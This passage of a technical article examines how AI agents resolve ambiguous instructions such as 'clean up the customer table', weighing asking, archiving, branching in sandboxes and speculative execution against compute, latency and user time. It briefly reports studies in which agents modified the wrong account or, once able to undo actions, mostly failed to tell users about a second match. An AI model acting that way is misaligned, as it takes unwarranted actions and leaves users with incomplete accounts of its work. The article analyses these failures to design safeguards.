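If the agent deletes the old customers, it assumes that the employee wants them gone, that "this year" means the calendar year, and that none of them has an unpaid invoice. The agent can check the invoices with a query, but it has to ask about the other two assumptions. Zhao and colleagues prove that if no permitted lookup can distinguish two situations, an agent that hasn't yet asked a question is equally likely to act in either. No query on the customer table can reveal whether the employee wants deletion, so more lookups can't replace the question.

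The agent should check some of the user's statements too. In the reservation tests, users sometimes added that there was only one match. Even when a count showed that this was false, the 18 agents that acted most reliably on a single match were more likely to act if the user said it (78%, up from 65%). The employee who says that nobody needs the old records could also be wrong.

Another safeguard is to require a detail that only the right user or record would match. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postal code to a retail test. When the lookup returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also required the customer's street, agents completed tasks about as often as they did with only one such customer, as long as the user was truthful and knew the street. A deletion tool could similarly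 require the employee to give the cut-off date.

#### Making actions reversible

The agent can sometimes replace a permanent action with a reversible one. Suppose it moves the old customers' records to an archive, where one command can restore them, and the loss from doing this wrongly is 2. The probability that the employee meant deletion is 0.62, so the expected loss from archiving is 0.38 × 2 = 0.76. That is less than the loss from asking, so the agent can archive the records and tell the employee what it has done.

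This depends on the employee finding out in time. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a way to undo their actions, and those that had held back became more willing to act. Of the 12 that acted when the search count included a second match, 11 told the user about that match in at most half of those runs. The software should therefore send the notice itself instead of leaving it to the language model.

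Ji and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for destructive commands, in which the operating system blocks them until someone confirms. This would work even if the agent were certain of the wrong interpretation. But people may approve requests out of habit, so the safeguard should apply only to actions with serious consequences.

Some actions have no reversible version. The agent can't recall an email sent to every customer, and if it deletes records, another system may react before anyone restores them. The agent needs specific confirmation before taking such an action, and if none arrives before the deadline, it should not act.

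## What several interpretations cost in compute and latency

A tracker's hypotheses multiply quickly, but each one takes only a little arithmetic. A text agent has far fewer, but it may need a separate language model call to write, score or test each one. Total compute and latency depend mainly on how far the agent develops each interpretation before choosing one.

### Four designs and their model calls

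In the simplest design, the model lists n interpretations and then scores each one. In the second, the agent writes a plan for each interpretation. In the third, it simulates questions and answers, as REVOIR does. In the fourth, it carries out every interpretation in full, each in its own sandbox (an isolated copy of the files or database).

In the table, m is the number of candidate questions and s is the number of steps in a full run. Each score requires a separate call.

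| Design | Model calls | With n = 5, m = 5, s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Written list | 1 + n | 6 |
| A plan for each | 1 + 2n | 11 |
| Simulated questions and answers | 2n + 3 + mn(2n + 2) | 313 |
| Full execution of each | 1 + n + ns | 106 |

Simulation needs the most calls because the agent repeats the same steps for every pair of a question and an interpretation. It writes the user's imagined reply, rescores all n interpretations, drafts a new plan and scores that plan against all n. Each of the 25 pairs takes 12 calls. The number of calls grows with the square of n, so ten interpretations would need 1,123. Most of these calls are short, though, while each step of a full run may read a long history and wait for a command to finish.

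An agent can reduce the 313 calls to 105 by scoring all the interpretations in one call, but the scores may get worse. Echarghaoui and colleagues found that BALAR's model tended to return nearly equal values when it had to make too many likelihood judgements at once. Answers then seem uninformative, so the agent can't distinguish good questions from useless ones.

### Call counts in practice

BALAR made an average of 306 model calls per medical conversation with Qwen2.5-32B. About 8 of these set up the initial dimensions and questions, and 254 added more. Each added dimension takes more calls than the last, because the model has to relate it to every existing question and relate every new question to all the dimensions. By the paper's formula, if each new dimension has three values and brings four new questions, the first expansion takes 16 calls and the sixth takes 56.

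In the detective cases, by contrast, BALAR made most of its calls at the start (276 of 362). It began with five dimensions, ten questions and five suspects, so it needed 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 likelihood tables before it asked anything.

The medical total includes about 21 calls that simulated the patient. Without them, BALAR used 13 or 14 calls for every question it asked. The small model that Echarghaoui and colleagues trained to imitate BALAR's questions needs only one call per question. Training moves much of the computation out of the conversation, which makes sense for a service that handles many similar requests but not for a single unusual one.

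The probability calculations themselves take little compute. Five dimensions with four values each give 1,024 combinations, and checking them against ten questions, five suspects and four possible answers takes about 200,000 small calculations.

The number of calls GOOD makes also grows faster than the number of goal lists it keeps. In each round it compares 30% of the possible pairs, which is 13 or 14 comparisons for ten lists and 57 for twenty. Ma and colleagues report a "modest increase in average cost per round" over agents that don't track goals.

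The systems report their costs in different units:

| System | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| JPDA tracker | 84 seconds for 300 scans, with nine objects meeting near one point |
| Multiple hypothesis tracker | 29.7 milliseconds to find the 1,000 best associations for 100 objects |
| Hidden Information State | 1.138 seconds per belief update late in the longest conversations |
| GOOD | 6 minutes per grocery run, against 4 without goal tracking |
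| BALAR | 306 model calls per medical conversation |
| REVOIR | 10,600 tokens per conversation at its smallest budget, against 2,600 for ReAct |
| LAMB | 18.5 seconds per household task |

### Reading the same context once

Suppose the agent's context is 20,000 tokens long and includes the conversation, the database schema and the migration script. The agent writes a 400-token plan for each of five interpretations. If it makes five separate calls, the model processes the context five times, or 100,000 tokens in all.

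Most of that processing is repeated. Before a model writes anything, it processes every input token and stores intermediate results for use with later tokens. In the usual design, the results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same 20,000 tokens, the server can therefore process those tokens once and reuse the results, which is called *prefix caching*. In the example, this reduces the input to be processed from 100,000 tokens to 20,000, plus a few words to identify each interpretation.

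The shared text has to match exactly from the first token. If the agent puts "The user wants duplicates merged" at the top of one prompt and "The user wants dates reformatted" at the top of another, the server can reuse almost nothing after that point, so the interpretation should come at the end. If all five requests start at the same instant, there are no stored results yet, and the server may process the context five times. Sending one request slightly ahead of the others avoids this.

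Providers usually charge something for cached tokens. On Anthropic's 2025 price list for its Claude Sonnet models, reading a token from the cache cost a tenth of the normal input price, storing one for five minutes cost 1.25 times the normal price, and an output token cost five times as much as an input token. With those ratios, the five plans cost:

| | No cache | Shared cache |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens processed from scratch | 100,000 | 20,000 |
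| Input tokens read from the cache | 0 | 80,000 |
| Output tokens | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total, in units of one normal input token | 110,000 | 43,000 |

A single plan would use 22,000 units. Five plans would use five times as much without a cache, but only about twice as much with a cache.

#### Why full runs share less

Sharing context between branches saves much less when each branch runs in full, because their histories differ after the first step. Suppose each run takes 20 steps, and each step adds 500 tokens to the history, 200 written by the model and 300 returned by a tool. One run then reads 495,000 tokens, mostly by rereading its own history. With caching, it costs about 103,000 units. Five runs that share the opening context cost about 425,000 units, or 4.1 times as much as one.

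Caching within each run still saves a great deal, since five runs would otherwise use almost 2.6 million units. But the agent can't expect to run five sandboxes with the compute of two, as it can with short plans. The copies of the database and any tests the agent runs on them also add to the total.

Keeping less history also reduces rereading. Ding and colleagues compared input lengths on 45 household tasks that LAMB and three other agents all completed. At the tenth step, LAMB's input was about 89% shorter than that of an agent that reread its full history, and by the twentieth it was 94% shorter.

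### Working in parallel

At 100 tokens a second, writing the five plans takes 20 seconds one after another, or 4 seconds if they are written at the same time. The model has to write each plan in order, because each token depends on the earlier tokens of that plan. But the merge plan doesn't depend on the reformatting plan, so the server can write both at once.

Parallel work shortens the wait, but the server still has to produce 2,000 output tokens, and the provider charges for all of them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues measured token use in a version of ReAct that drew several responses at each step. A conversation used 17,300 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens with five responses, and 67,100 input tokens and 6,900 output tokens with twenty. A cache could remove much of the extra input, since the responses start from the same conversation, but not the extra output.

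Output also often affects speed more than input does. In Ding and colleagues' household tests, Qwen3-32B read about 202,000 tokens per task, wrote 479 and took 27 seconds, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash read 81,000, wrote 13,400 and took 133 seconds. The comparison is rough because the two models may have run on different hardware. GPT-OSS-120B took even longer than DeepSeek, though it wrote far less.

#### Waiting for the slowest call

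A batch of parallel calls takes as long as its slowest call. Echarghaoui and colleagues say this of BALAR, which sends most of its independent calls together. The more calls in a batch, the more likely it is to include a slow one. If 1 in 100 calls takes 10 seconds instead of the usual 1, a batch of five includes a slow call about 5% of the time, and a batch of 250 about 92% of the time. The agent could proceed without the last few scores, or send a second copy of any call that is running late.

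Some calls also have to wait for others. The agent can't simulate a reply until it has written the question, or revise its plan until it has the reply. The simulated design has seven stages that must run in order: listing the interpretations, weighting them, writing questions, simulating replies, reweighting, drafting new plans and scoring those plans. If every call takes a second, running the 313 calls one at a time takes more than five minutes. Running each stage's calls in parallel cuts that to about seven seconds at best, however many servers are available.

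A delay of a few seconds matters much more to someone operating a robot than to someone waiting for a database migration. *I See What You Want* (2026) tested VIM, a system that infers an operator's intent so that the robot can take over. VIM averaged 0.70 to 0.81 seconds per request, depending on the task. GPT-4o averaged 3.09 to 3.53 seconds, and Luna, another general model, averaged 1.92 to 2.27. According to the paper, when inference takes more than two seconds, the inferred intent can lag behind what the robot is doing, because many movements last only a few seconds.

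VIM also reduced the time people spent steering, by 34.6% compared with GPT-4o and 39.8% compared with Luna. People therefore steered longer with Luna than with GPT-4o, even though Luna answered faster. On a sweeping task, neither general model produced a usable guess.

Fu and colleagues avoid some of the delay by having their robot arm retrieve skills that a language model wrote earlier, instead of generating new code while the operator is moving. Stopping at 95% coverage only avoids sorting the remaining goal proposals, because the parallel calls have already generated them.

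### Committing, branching and asking

Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how bad a mistake would be. Let one attempt cost 1, and let r be the cost of an error, including the work of repairing it and doing the job again. The leading interpretation is right with probability 0.7. If the agent commits to it, the expected cost is

1 + 0.3r

If the agent runs all five interpretations in sandboxes, the total is 5, assuming that one of them is right and that something reliably picks it out. Branching therefore has the lower total when 1 + 0.3r is greater than 5, so r must be above about 13.3.

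The threshold falls if the branches share work. With the cached prices above, five full runs cost 4.1 instead of 5, and branching is the better choice when r exceeds about 10.4. If comparing five short plans is enough to choose between the interpretations, the threshold falls to about 3.2.

The break-even value of r rises if the right interpretation may be missing. If there is a 5% chance that none of the five is right, branching takes 5 + 0.05r units of compute on average, and r has to be above 16 for branching to be worthwhile.

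#### How many branches to run

The agent can run any number of branches from one to five. Suppose their probabilities are 0.70, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. Each new branch takes one unit of compute and reduces the risk of error by its own probability, so a branch with probability p is worth adding when r is greater than 1/p.

| Branch added | Probability | Worth adding when r is above |
|---|---|---|
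| Second | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| Third | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 20 |
| Fifth | 0.02 | 50 |

At r = 14, the loss is 5.2 from committing, 5 from running all five branches, and 3.98 from running only the first three, which is the lowest of the three. The fifth branch is worthwhile only when the loss from an error is at least 50 times the loss from an attempt, and when errors are that serious, it would usually be better to ask the user.

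### The price of a question

Asking costs very little in tokens. The main cost is the user's time, plus any harm from the delay. If q is the price of a question and the answer is reliable, asking and then acting costs

1 + q

Asking is better than committing when q is less than 0.3r, and better than running all five branches when q is less than 4.

Suppose an attempt costs 50 cents and the employee's time is worth $40 an hour. Reading and answering the question takes 30 seconds, or 33 cents of the employee's time. The reply arrives after ten minutes, and each minute of delay to the migration costs 5 cents, so the delay adds 50 cents. The question therefore costs 83 cents, and q is about 1.7. If the employee is in a meeting and replies after two hours, the delay costs $6 and q rises to about 12.7.

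| Cost of an error (r) | Commit | Run all five | Ask, reply in 10 minutes | Ask, reply in 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 5 | 2.7 | 13.7 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 2.7 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 16 | 5 | 2.7 | 13.7 |

If the employee replies quickly, the agent should commit to one interpretation when an error would matter little, and ask otherwise. Branching is best only in the bottom row, and only if the employee is away.

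Even that case requires a way to choose the right result without the employee. A test suite might do this for a programming task, but no test can determine what "clean up the customer table" meant. If the employee has to choose, the agent still waits two hours. Reviewing five versions of the table at a minute each would also cost $3.33 of the employee's time, ten times as much as answering the question. Producing and reviewing several versions makes more sense if the employee hasn't settled on a goal and needs to see examples.

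At 50 cents an attempt, the four extra branches cost as much as three minutes of the employee's time, but at 5 cents they cost as much as 18 seconds. Cheaper models therefore strengthen the case for branching instead of asking the employee, at least where a program can check the results.

#### How existing systems price attention

Echarghaoui and colleagues advise setting BALAR's question limit to the number the user is willing to answer. This is easy to explain, but it doesn't penalize any question within the limit and rules out all further questions, however useful they would be.

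Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead penalize long messages, using REVOIR's word budgets. With a 100-word budget, a 130-word question gets a penalty of 0.3 and a 90-word question gets none. This encourages short questions but doesn't discourage asking many of them. Ten 90-word questions would get no penalty, though they would take nearly four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. There is also no penalty for interrupting the user or for waiting.

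They assume that the user bears most of the cost and that tokens are a minor expense. That seems right in terms of money. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, REVOIR's smallest token total would cost about 7 cents, less than the cost of seven seconds of the employee's time. But the assumption doesn't account for delay, and the user may have to wait while the agent simulates 25 replies.

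They also compared methods under different penalties per question, subtracted from an answer score between 0 and 1. When the first answer was final, REVOIR did best once the penalty exceeded 0.008 points per question. Below that, a method that sampled many responses did better. At its smallest budget, REVOIR asked 1.94 questions and scored 0.042 points more than a direct answer, so with a penalty above about 0.022 points per question, the direct answer would be better than any REVOIR budget they tested.

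### Starting work before the user replies

While the agent waits for the user to answer a question, it can start the most probable task in a sandbox and discard the work if the user wanted something else. Engineers call this *speculative execution*. Processors do the same when they guess which instructions a program will need next.

Suppose the job takes ten minutes and the employee replies after five. The agent cancels any wrong branch as soon as the reply arrives, so each cancelled branch uses half the compute of a full attempt.

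| Strategy | Average time until the job is done | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the reply, then start | 15 minutes | 1 |
| Start the leading interpretation | 11.5 minutes | 1.15 |
| Start all five | 10 minutes | 3 |

Starting the leading interpretation saves 3.5 minutes and adds 0.15 of an attempt. At 50 cents an attempt and 5 cents a minute, the time saved is worth about 18 cents and the extra work costs 7.5 cents. Starting the other four as well saves another 1.5 minutes, worth 7.5 cents, but costs 92.5 cents more. That would make sense only if a minute of delay cost more than about 62 cents.

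The saving also depends on how likely the leading interpretation is. If five interpretations are equally likely, starting on one of them would, on average, save only a minute and waste 0.4 of an attempt, so the agent would do better to start with the steps that all five share.

Speculation is safe only if the agent can discard the results, so the sandbox has to block outgoing email. The agent also has to keep the real table unchanged until the reply arrives, or check for changes before it applies the result. If a salesperson adds a customer during those five minutes, copying the finished table back would delete the new record.
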